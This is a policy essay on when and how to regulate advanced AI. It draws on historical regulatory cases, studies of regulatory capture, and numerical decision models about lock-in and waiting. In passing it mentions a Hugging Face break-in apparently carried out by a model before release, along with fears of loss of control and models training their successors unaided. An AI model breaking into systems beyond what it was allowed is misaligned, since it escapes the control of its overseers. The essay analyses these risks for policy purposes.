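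Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a clear way to score the result. Progress on messier work could be slower, which may reconcile the doubled pace on these tasks with Anthropic's statement that it had not yet observed enough to meet the threshold.

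Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic argued that publishing it could help other developers speed up too, which is plausible but also convenient for the company. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

This case is about as favourable to an expectation trigger as any is likely to be, because the company wrote the threshold itself, let an evaluator in and then declared the threshold met. A company that wanted to avoid new duties could forecast slower progress, and nobody outside would have the data to contradict it. A legal version would need to let officials see the evidence in confidence, as the NIH did with companies' trade secrets in 1980, and to let them make their own forecast.

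### Harm already done

A law that applies only after harm occurs doesn't require forecasts. Investigators can count deaths and stolen files, and the count means the same thing however the technology changes. A developer can still hide an incident or dispute its cause, but it can't escape the law by training the model differently.

A legal trigger based on harm that has already happened works well for small, repeated harms, and most product law relies on one, but it comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. A lower threshold helps. A legislature could count any case in which a model breaks into a computer without permission, instead of requiring death or injury, as SB 53 does for a loss of control. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have triggered a report under that test, without anyone having to argue about what a later model might do.

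### Writing a narrower bill

These triggers work better together, and a law can use different ones for different duties. A compute threshold is good enough for deciding which developers must notify officials and let testers in, because a mistake there means some paperwork for a company. Blocking a model has much larger consequences, so it should depend on tests, incidents and a reasoned forecast. Officials also need the power to apply the rules to a model below the compute threshold, as the EU's AI Office can.

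Casar's next project would be a good place to try this. In November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republican votes. Reason notes that the September Act uses the term only once and doesn't define it, so the drafters would have to write a definition.

A law could ban any model that trains its successor without human help. Axios reported in May that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of a model doing this by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. But a company could stay within the law by keeping one employee to press a button, and AI would be doing nearly all of the research long before a model could train its successor alone.

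A better trigger would be the speed of progress, for example twice the rate of a stated earlier period, with AI responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic may already meet that test, on METR's figures. Separating AI's contribution from the effect of more chips and staff requires the kind of access METR had. The bill should therefore give officials that access, including to the evidence Anthropic redacted, and have the doubling trigger a review. Making the doubling a crime would give companies a reason to stop measuring it.

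## What the cases show about lock-in and lobbying

Governments have revised most of the frameworks in these cases. The first major change came anywhere from about one year to 33 years after the original decision. A change counts as major if it substantially altered what companies, scientists or hobbyists had to do.

| Case and start | Trigger | Legal level | Years to first major revision | What forced it | Who asked for what |
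|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US, 1976 | Joining DNA from different organisms | Guideline | 2.5 | Evidence that the bacteria were harmless, and pressure from scientists | Scientists: lighter rules. Universities: no stricter local laws |
| Engineered crops, US, 1987 | DNA from a plant pest | Rule | 33, until a court restored the old rule | Auditors, Congress and developers' complaints | Companies: federal oversight, later exemptions. Environmental groups: wider coverage |
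| Engineered crops, EU, 1990 | Genetic change that does not occur naturally | Statute | 11 (36 for the trigger) | Governments that blocked approvals, later a court ruling | Campaigners and small farmers: strict rules. Seed companies: lighter ones |
| Commercial drones, US, 2007 | Flying an "aircraft" for business | Policy notice under a 1958 statute | 9 | An act of Congress and thousands of exemption requests | Pilots: strict limits. Drone companies: looser ones |
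| Hobby drones, US, 2012 | Flying for fun under a club's guidelines | Statute | 6.7 | Many more drones, and a planned rule on identifying them | Hobbyists: a lasting exemption |
| Fusion, US, 2023 | Radioactive material from a fusion machine | Commission decision, then statute | None yet | | Companies and state regulators: byproduct rules |
| AI reporting, US, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Executive order | 1.2 | A new president | Republicans: repeal |
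| AI Act, EU, 2024 | Intended use, or 10^25 FLOP for models | Statute | 2 | Late standards and unprepared governments | Chief executives: a two-year pause |

The figures depend partly on which changes count as major. USDA added a quicker notification route for some crops in 1993, and counting it as major would cut the American crop figure from 33 years to about six.

Five of the seven revisions made the rules lighter. The exceptions were Europe's 2001 crop law, which national governments demanded, and the repeal of the hobbyists' exemption, which commercial drone companies wanted. Seven revisions are too few to prove much, but they should worry a government that starts with light rules and plans to tighten them later, as the United States has done with fusion.

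### Three explanations of lock-in

Scholars often explain lock-in by path dependence, in which choices that people make because of passing conditions can persist long after those conditions change (Puffert, *Path Dependence*). Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, traces this to increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes it more attractive to continue than to turn back. He thinks politics is especially prone to this for four reasons, which Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) lists: political change requires many people to act together, political life is dense with institutions, people in power can use their authority to gain more of it, and politics is complex and opaque.

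The legal level of the first choice was not decisive for lock-in, because the table does not show guidelines changing fastest and statutes slowest. The slowest framework to change was a rule, while the three statutes took 2, 6.7 and 11 years. The FAA could have withdrawn its 2007 notice on commercial drones at any time, but the 1958 statute behind it would still have required an airworthiness certificate. It therefore makes more sense to compare cases by the highest law that stood in the way of change. American crops are even harder to explain by this measure, because in 2000 Congress gave USDA the power to use a weed trigger.

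Another explanation is that a framework gives some groups an interest in defending it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes a case noticed by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, in which large American firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. Viscusi presumed that they liked the barrier it created for newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia, because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public supports it.

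The interests explanation fits the hobbyists well, since they defended their exemption for years. It also fits recombinant DNA, where nobody had a stake in keeping the strict rules and they were relaxed quickly. It fits American crops badly, because the big seed companies' trade groups supported the 2020 reform. It fits Europe badly too, because the law's strongest defenders there were campaigners and small farmers, who had not invested in complying with it.

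A strict rule can also weaken the lobbying against it, because companies that leave the field have less reason to push for reform. The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) reports that more than a third of companies working on gene-edited crops scaled back or stopped that work after the 2018 European court ruling. The institute campaigns for lighter rules, but the effect is plausible.

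Courts are the third possible explanation, and they account for some of the turns in these cases. The 2024 ruling on American crops restored a trigger that USDA had spent years trying to replace. But USDA withdrew its proposals in 2015 and 2017 without a court order, and Europe's crop law was already 28 years old at the time of the 2018 ruling. The response to a ruling also seems to depend on what rules remain. When a court struck down drone registration, it left a gap that Congress filled within seven months. The 2024 crop ruling left a complete set of old rules in force, so there was no urgent need for new ones.

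None of the three explanations accounts for deadlock, which occurred in both crop cases. Many people disliked the existing rules, but different groups could block any replacement they disliked more. American developers resisted a weed trigger, while environmental groups fought the exemptions in court. The AI Act went through much the same lawmaking process as Europe's crop laws, yet the EU amended it in eight months because companies wanted a delay and many governments were not ready either. Deadlock fits the table better than the other explanations, but this is weak support, since it is easy to find a decent explanation for eight cases after looking at them.

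*Controlling Controversial Science* (McManigal, 2013) tested Pierson's ideas more carefully, using archives and more than 40 interviews to compare policy on engineered crops and embryonic stem cells in Britain and the United States. When engineered food arrived in the 1990s, the United States had a working regulatory system, while Europe's was incomplete and mad cow disease had shaken the public. McManigal thinks this difference may have mattered at least as much as public opinion or interest groups.

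With stem cells, the countries' positions were reversed. Britain passed a statute on embryo research in 1990 and went on to permit the work. The United States had no comparable framework, and in 2001 President George W. Bush barred federal funding for research on newly created stem cells. For both technologies, the country with a working framework ended up more permissive, whether the framework came from old laws or a new one. These are only a few outcomes, and mad cow disease alone could explain much of Europe's caution.

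The effects of early choices can also fade. Kenneally and O'Farrell (2026), in *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation*, find that the American and European crop systems have become more alike over time, which a strong version of path dependence would not predict. Kuzma (2022) studies American crop oversight through "focusing events", sudden events that draw attention to a problem. Such events seem most likely to change a law when legislators are already rewriting it. The release of ChatGPT led to changes in the AI Act while it was still a draft, whereas after Bayer's unapproved rice escaped, Congress asked for better record-keeping but did not change the plant-pest trigger.

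### A standard for showing capture

People often blame lobbying when a bad rule survives or a good one fails. Carpenter and Moss think they do so too readily. Under their definition, an industry has captured regulation only if it steers it away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly". To show this, an investigator has to do three things:

- Describe the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
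- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have since quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one interested observer expected. They think the old airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find the industry's intent and action hard to prove.

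The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That test works when an agency ignores a clear mandate, but new technologies often come under laws written for something else. The 1957 plant-pest law, for example, is no guide to what Congress wanted for engineered bluegrass. The test also works poorly when a group has persuaded the legislators themselves, as the hobbyists did.

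### Grading the cases

An industry can get what it asked for because officials already agreed with it, and a decision that the industry did cause can still turn out well. The table therefore lists the request, the cause of the decision and the result separately. It includes groups other than companies because Carpenter and Moss accept that other interests can capture a regulator.

| Who asked for what | Did they get it? | Did they cause it? | Was it bad for the public? | Evidence of capture |
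|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion companies: byproduct rules | Yes | Unclear | Not shown | Weak |
| Scientists: lighter rules for DNA research | Yes | Partly | No | Very weak |
| US crop developers: no weed trigger | Yes | Probably | Somewhat | Moderate |
| European campaigners: strict crop rules | For decades | Partly | Probably | Disputed |
| Model aircraft hobbyists: a lasting exemption | For 6.7 years | Yes | Yes, by 2016 | Strong except on intent |
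| European AI companies: lighter duties for models | In part | Probably | Too early to say | Weak |
| US AI companies: weaker state bills | Often | Plausibly | Too early to say | Weak |

The hobbyists come closest to meeting the standard, because they won their exemption themselves and defended it after it had begun to obstruct safety rules. But there is no good evidence that they knew they were acting against the public interest. In 2012 they could honestly believe that the exemption was harmless, though that was harder to believe by 2016.

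American crop developers had unusually good access to regulators. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* describes regulators who cooperated with industry while non-governmental organisations had little access. USDA also dropped the weed trigger after complaints that its 2017 proposal would hinder innovation. But the lighter rules for engineered food have held up well, so the case for capture is limited to what USDA failed to review. At most, this is what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which an industry reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation.

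Whether Europe's strict crop law served the public interest depends on how that interest is defined. The law did a lot of damage to economic welfare, and campaigners helped cause that damage. But many Europeans did not want the crops, so the law may have served the public interest quite well if that means what voters and their governments repeatedly chose.

Fusion companies meet the requirements for intent and action, but nobody has shown that the decision harmed the public. The same is true of the scientists who lobbied against laws on recombinant DNA.

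Companies sometimes ask for regulation, as Monsanto did in 1986 and Anthropic did with California's SB 53. Under an older theory associated with the economist George Stigler, such requests are suspect because strict rules can keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the recent worry is mostly "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken regulation or its enforcement. Their examples include federal preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. The same concern applies to federal AI bills that would displace state law, although a bill that replaced state duties with adequate federal ones would not be corrosive.

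Groups other than AI companies also have something to protect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, among others. A rule that kept AI out of legal work might protect clients, lawyers' incomes or both.

### Studies of AI companies' influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers consider, came up most often, in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10.

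Most of the experts were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of strict rules that protect large companies. But most did not think American AI policy had already been captured. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it would be to agree on a definition of the public interest. The study helps explain how companies try to influence policy, but it can't show how often they succeed.

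Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 "capture mechanisms" and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, along with frequent claims that regulation stifles innovation. Two people labelled each article independently, then resolved their differences through discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

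How often lobbying appeared also depended heavily on the source of the articles. It was in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers had collected themselves, but only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they are not measuring how much capture occurs, and most of what they count is evidence of action by Carpenter and Moss's standard. For example, they count a private meeting with an official, which may change nothing.

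The largest of these studies, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found less support for the common suspicion of information capture, in which companies overwhelm agencies with technical information. The study covered 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals related to AI. Companies cited fewer sources than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil-society groups about 2.3 times as many.

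Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. But they measured what commenters supplied, not whether agencies acted on it. Companies may also save their best arguments for private meetings.

Spending figures are even weaker evidence. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of that money went to groups that wanted to block state AI rules (Stan, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, 2026), but Anthropic's went to supporters of safety rules. The total is therefore little help in judging which policies the money supported.

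Lobbying is growing as well. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*), about twice their average quarterly spending in 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These figures show that the companies are trying hard to influence policy, but they don't measure whether the lobbying works.

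### Where AI differs

A fusion plant stays where its owner builds it, and inspectors can visit it for decades. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't get the copies back. Even if a government corrected its law within a month, it couldn't undo the release. Engineered crops are the closest precedent, because Scotts' bentgrass spread beyond its test plots. Models that stay on a company's own servers are much easier to control, because the company can switch them off.

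Rules for AI may also be easier to change because companies replace their models often. A fusion company may design a plant around Part 30 and run it for thirty years, whereas an AI company has less invested in the tests an old rule required. However, a rule can create groups that benefit from keeping it. If Congress required audits by licensed verifiers, the verifiers would have a good reason to defend that requirement even if better methods appeared.

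Speed is a more serious problem. The two revisions that tightened a framework took 6.7 and 11 years. If the training compute needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of more than 1,500 in 6.7 years. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) warns that early decisions about AI institutions can have lasting effects even though experts disagree about how the technology will develop. AI rules have changed faster than most others in the table, but both revisions to them removed or delayed duties.

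Regulators in the earlier cases could usually find experts outside the industry. University and government scientists could test *E. coli* K-12 in their own laboratories, and the NRC's advisory committee could calculate how much tritium a fusion plant would burn. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and outsiders depend on them for access. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and an information gap between industry and regulators all make capture more likely. AI has all three, so the weak evidence of capture in fusion and recombinant DNA gives little reason to expect that AI regulators will avoid it.

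The worst plausible outcome may also be far larger for AI than for the earlier technologies. A drone could bring down an airliner, and a badly run fusion plant could force its neighbours to evacuate, but people could investigate these accidents and change the rules afterwards. Some AI researchers fear a disaster that would leave nobody able to do so. Recombinant DNA is the closest of the earlier cases, because some scientists feared that an engineered microbe could spread disease widely. The strict rules that followed lasted only a few years, but Europe's strict rules on genetically modified crops have lasted for decades.

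## Choosing under uncertainty: a decision model with numbers

Whether a government should err toward lax or strict rules depends partly on how long each mistake would last. The advisory committee on fusion described its own question as a decision problem of this kind.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a new technology is highly hazardous with probability p and otherwise fairly harmless. The government starts with lax or strict rules, later learns which kind of technology it has, and changes the rules if it chose wrongly.

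A lax start is a mistake if the hazard is high. People then suffer a yearly harm H (after subtracting any benefits) for the L years it takes to tighten the rules, and switching costs a one-off amount S. A strict start is a mistake if the hazard is low. Society then loses a yearly benefit B for the R years it takes to relax the rules, and again pays S. The expected costs are:

lax start = p × (H × L + S)

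strict start = (1 − p) × (B × R + S)

Setting these equal gives

break-even p = (B × R + S) / (B × R + H × L + 2S)

Above this probability, starting with strict rules has the lower expected loss. For example, suppose in arbitrary units that the harm is 50 a year, the lost benefit is 5 a year, the loss from switching rules is 10, and strict rules take ten years to relax. Starting with strict rules by mistake then results in a loss of 5 × 10 + 10 = 60.

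| Years to tighten lax rules | Yearly harm | Cost of a lax mistake | Cost of a strict mistake | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 160 | 60 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 50 | 510 | 60 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,010 | 60 | 0.06 |

Suppose a technology has a one in five chance of being highly hazardous. If the government can tighten lax rules in three years, starting with lax rules has an expected loss of 32, compared with 48 for strict rules, so it should start with lax rules. If tightening takes ten years, the expected loss from starting lax rises to 102, while the strict figure stays at 48. The government should then start with strict rules because of the longer lock-in, even though the technology is no more dangerous.

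Lock-in of strict rules has the opposite effect. If relaxing them took 36 years, as it did for the trigger in Europe's crop law, the break-even figure in the first row would rise from 0.27 to 0.54. If it took two and a half years, as with the NIH guidelines, the figure would fall to 0.12. If switching were free and both corrections took equally long, the figure would depend only on the harm and the benefit. Lock-in therefore changes the choice mainly when one kind of mistake lasts longer than the other.

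Three years looks optimistic for tightening a framework. Tightening took 6.7 and 11 years in the two earlier cases where governments did it, which would put the break-even figure at about 0.15 and 0.10 respectively.

### The value of waiting

In this model the government learns the truth on a fixed schedule, but in practice it can sometimes delay an irreversible step to learn more first. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this choice for wild land that a developer wants to build on. They showed that the chance to learn more adds value to leaving the land alone, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker. Economists call this added value quasi-option value.

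Suppose a company could publish a model's weights, which it can never take back. Over ten years, the public would gain 5 a year if the model is safe and lose 50 a year if it is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is 5%. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 500 = 22.5, which is better than never publishing. Waiting is better still if a year of testing would settle whether the model is safe. The company could then publish only a safe model, and the public would get nine years of gains, for an expected value of 0.95 × 45 = 42.75.

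The gain comes entirely from the testing. If the company waited a year and learned nothing, the expected value would fall to 20.25. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition for quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher also made an assumption that is crucial for AI. As Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*, they assumed that information would arrive with time whatever anyone decided.

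People on both sides of the AI debate recommend waiting, but one side wants to delay the technology and the other wants to delay the rules. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a climate policy example that shows when each makes sense. In it, delaying action can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour acting early. Rules can also be partly irreversible, because a company can't recover what it spent on equipment it needed only to comply.

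### Why a better technology might need to spread more slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman applied similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, every industry can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability.

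In the numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. If a disaster strikes, half of the industries using the technology at that time cannot stop using it.

In the model, industries should adopt the new technology gradually, beginning where a disaster would do the least damage. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. Surprisingly, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, because it would do more damage in a disaster and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

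The second result depends heavily on the assumption that damage never ends. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year. In an industry that can't switch back, damage that starts at 1 a year and grows 2.6% a year has a present value of 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. At 3.8% growth, the present value is 1 / (0.04 − 0.038), or 500. If people found a way to stop the damage after ten or twenty years, the best delay would presumably be much shorter. If the damage in an industry is smaller than what the technology produces there, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

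The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution. Their argument about companies is more robust. A company that bears only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early. A tax could correct this, but officials would need a damage estimate for every industry. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date and let the others choose. In their model, some version of that policy always beats no regulation, which is a good argument for a hybrid approach.

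### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only in real use, and reaches nearly the opposite recommendation.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 5 a year and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 50 a year. Let p be the probability that it is harmful. If nobody could learn whether it is harmful, using it would be worthwhile only for p below 0.10. Suppose instead that one year of full use reveals the truth and the government can then withdraw it. Over two years, the expected gain is (5 − 50p) + 5(1 − p), which is positive for p up to about 0.18. Over ten years, a safe technology would bring nine good years after the first, and the limit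 rises to about 0.53. The government should then allow even a technology that is slightly more likely than not to be harmful, because the damage would last only one year.

The conclusion weakens if nobody can withdraw the technology. Gans finds that an optimist should then slow down, while a pessimist may still want to allow a little use to learn about it. He thinks laboratories can test many physical products well but will miss harms that depend on how people respond, such as students losing motivation because AI can do their assignments.

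*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that knows at least as much as the regulator but doesn't bear all the harm. People learn about the technology both by using it and as time passes. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. If the company stays below the cap, it does so because bad news may still arrive, and its caution also helps the public.

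This advice helps a regulator choose the form of a rule but not where to set the cap. The regulator still has to start with a probability that the technology is harmful and measure the technology's scale. For AI, that would bring back all the problems of training compute and capability tests.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Nobody knows p for advanced AI. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by taking the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubling it to allow for lesser disasters. Even winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagree. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think such fears are overblown.

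A break-even figure helps a little, because officials only have to decide whether the true value is above or below it. If the break-even figure is 0.11 and every serious estimate falls between 0.2 and 0.6, they can choose without agreeing on an estimate. If the estimates run from 0.01 to 0.5, the model can't settle the choice, but it does show which disagreement matters.

Catastrophes pose a different problem, because the break-even probability becomes too small to be useful. If a lax mistake would cause a loss of a million units, that probability falls to about 0.00006, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster that precisely. Anyone who can describe a conceivable catastrophe could then justify almost any restriction. Someone could use the same reasoning to oppose the restriction by describing how it might lead to a catastrophe, for example by letting a more reckless developer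 take the lead.

The model also assumes that strict rules prevent all the harm. If they prevent only a tenth of it because developers abroad carry on, a high hazard that does 50 of harm a year for ten years leads to a total loss of 510 under lax rules and 450 under strict ones. Strict rules then reduce the loss by only 60, which equals the loss from adopting them when the hazard is low, so the break-even probability of a high hazard rises from 0.11 to 0.5. For AI, whether a rule would work may matter more than whether that probability is 10% or 20%.

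### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The precautionary position is that people who want to deploy a dangerous technology should first show that it is safe enough. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that bad forecasts deserve more weight than good ones when humanity's survival is at stake. An open letter in March 2023, signed by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among others, asked laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories were to use the time to write protocols that would make such models "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

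The best argument for this position is that a society that waits too long can still adopt the technology later and get most of its benefits, but one that loses control of it may not get to decide again. Companies also have too little reason to be careful, since they don't pay for all the damage they cause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add that holding companies liable won't fix this if they are more optimistic than everyone else, because they won't expect to have to pay.

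Supporters of permissionless innovation would let people use a new technology by default. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who popularised the phrase in a 2014 book, thinks a technology should be restricted only when there is a good case that serious harm is likely. Sam Altman has a related view of AI. Guerreiro and colleagues quote him as saying that the risks are real but that the only appropriate way to address them is "to ship product and learn".

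Their strongest argument is that a ban prevents people from getting the evidence that would justify lifting it. Forecasts of harm are often wrong, and using a technology shows what harm it actually does. General law still punishes fraud and negligence. Legal risk can also discourage useful work that nobody meant to stop. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

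Permissionless innovation is the better policy for harms that appear early and that a government can reverse, such as bad homework help from a chatbot. Precaution is better for harms that would be very hard to undo, such as the publication of a model that helps people make biological weapons. Learning from deployment is no use in such cases, because the evidence would come from the disaster that regulators were trying to prevent. Supporters of the two policies can agree on most of this and still disagree about how many of AI's dangers would be very hard to undo.

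Gans takes a position between them in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024). He accepts that AI's unintended consequences may be hard to reverse, and recommends small experiments that would expose harms while people can still limit them.

### What it is worth to correct mistakes faster

A government that can't find out p can still reduce the losses from its mistakes. For the earlier technology with a one in five chance of being highly hazardous, if correcting either mistake takes ten years, the best choice is a strict start, with an expected loss of 48. The next table shows how that loss changes if the government improves one thing at a time.

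| Improvement | Best start | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Strict | 48 |
| Tightening lax rules takes three years | Lax | 32 |
| Hybrid criteria separate the riskier third of designs | Strict for that third, lax for the rest | 27 |
| Relaxing strict rules takes three years | Strict | 20 |

The hybrid in the table cuts the expected cost by more than 40%, even with rough sorting. It assumes that half of the designs in the riskier group are hazardous, along with 5% of the others. In practice, companies may design around the sorting criteria, as Scotts did with its bluegrass.

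Starting strict and relaxing quickly is the most valuable improvement on these numbers. It also seems easier than starting light and tightening quickly, since five of the seven earlier revisions loosened the rules. But a promise to relax quickly has to be credible, and the evidence on whether governments keep such promises is mixed.

### Sunset clauses and delegated powers

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This limits how long an overly strict rule can last, but it can also remove a rule that people need. Putting an expiry date on an exemption limits how long regulation can stay too lax.

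Governments seldom use sunset clauses. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws on misinformation and disinformation, found that sunset clauses and mandatory reviews were uncommon except in measures against COVID-19. In January 2021, the US health department adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would have expired unless the department reviewed them, but it withdrew the rule in 2022. Renewal can also become routine. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

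Delegated powers can shorten both kinds of mistake, because they let an agency tighten or relax a rule. The European Commission, for example, can change the AI Act's compute threshold. American agencies face more obstacles. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that their rulemaking is too slow to keep up with improvements in AI training efficiency. A delegated power also has no effect if the agency doesn't use it, as USDA's missing weed trigger shows.

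### Do scheduled reviews happen?

The most useful evidence comes from *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), a search for American programmes of "planned adaptation", in which the government commits in advance to reconsider a rule and gathers new evidence for the review. Of 32 initiatives reported as efforts to revise existing rules, only five met this definition. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them.

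Five out of 32 suggests that a review clause alone achieves little. But it isn't a success rate for all regulation, because the researchers started from a list of suggestions rather than a random sample.

The best of the five is the review of air quality standards. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reconsider the standard for each major pollutant every five years. The agency regularly missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. Still, it completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. The standard for airborne particles changed the most. As scientists learned that the smallest particles were the most harmful, the EPA narrowed the standard from all suspended particles to those under 10 micrometres, then added a limit for those under 2.5.

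Congress also gave the EPA more money for particle research than the agency had requested, and researchers focused on questions that would come up in the next review. McCray and colleagues think this is a major advantage of planned adaptation, since nobody has much reason to study a question the government treats as closed.

In all five programmes, one group assessed the evidence and another decided what to do about it. For instance, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the department that regulates aviation after a dispute over failing cargo doors on the DC-10 airliner. Authorities have carried out more than 80% of the board's recommendations. Outsiders also usually had to impose planned adaptation, because agencies didn't want to reopen old decisions. This is another reason to doubt the NRC's reopening clause on fusion, which relies on the agency's own staff.

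A deadline also needs somebody willing to enforce it. Another American law requires that every ten years agencies review many rules that affect small businesses, and in the 1990s Congress let people sue over missed reviews. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Sundown for the SUNSET Rule?* notes that almost nobody has sued. The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) says that researchers have done little research on how well periodic reviews work.

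A five-year review cycle alone would be too slow for AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top mark for adaptability to laws that require a review when particular technological advances occur. This approach makes sense if the law also sets a fixed review date as a backstop.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product on a limited number of users under supervision. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a limited trial followed by a decision to approve or withdraw the product is the best policy in their model, even when the regulator can't tell what the developer believes. But if nobody can reverse a release, the trial loses its purpose and the regulator has to either allow or forbid the release.

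More than 50 financial regulators have adopted sandboxes since Britain introduced the idea in 2015. This shows that regulators and companies like sandboxes, but not that sandboxes prevent harm. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 by releasing its Mythos model to a restricted group first.

A small trial can easily miss a harm that appears only at scale, such as the effect of millions of people getting their news from the same model. Such a trial also limits the number of users but not what the model can do. A sandbox of this kind would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because that happened before any release.
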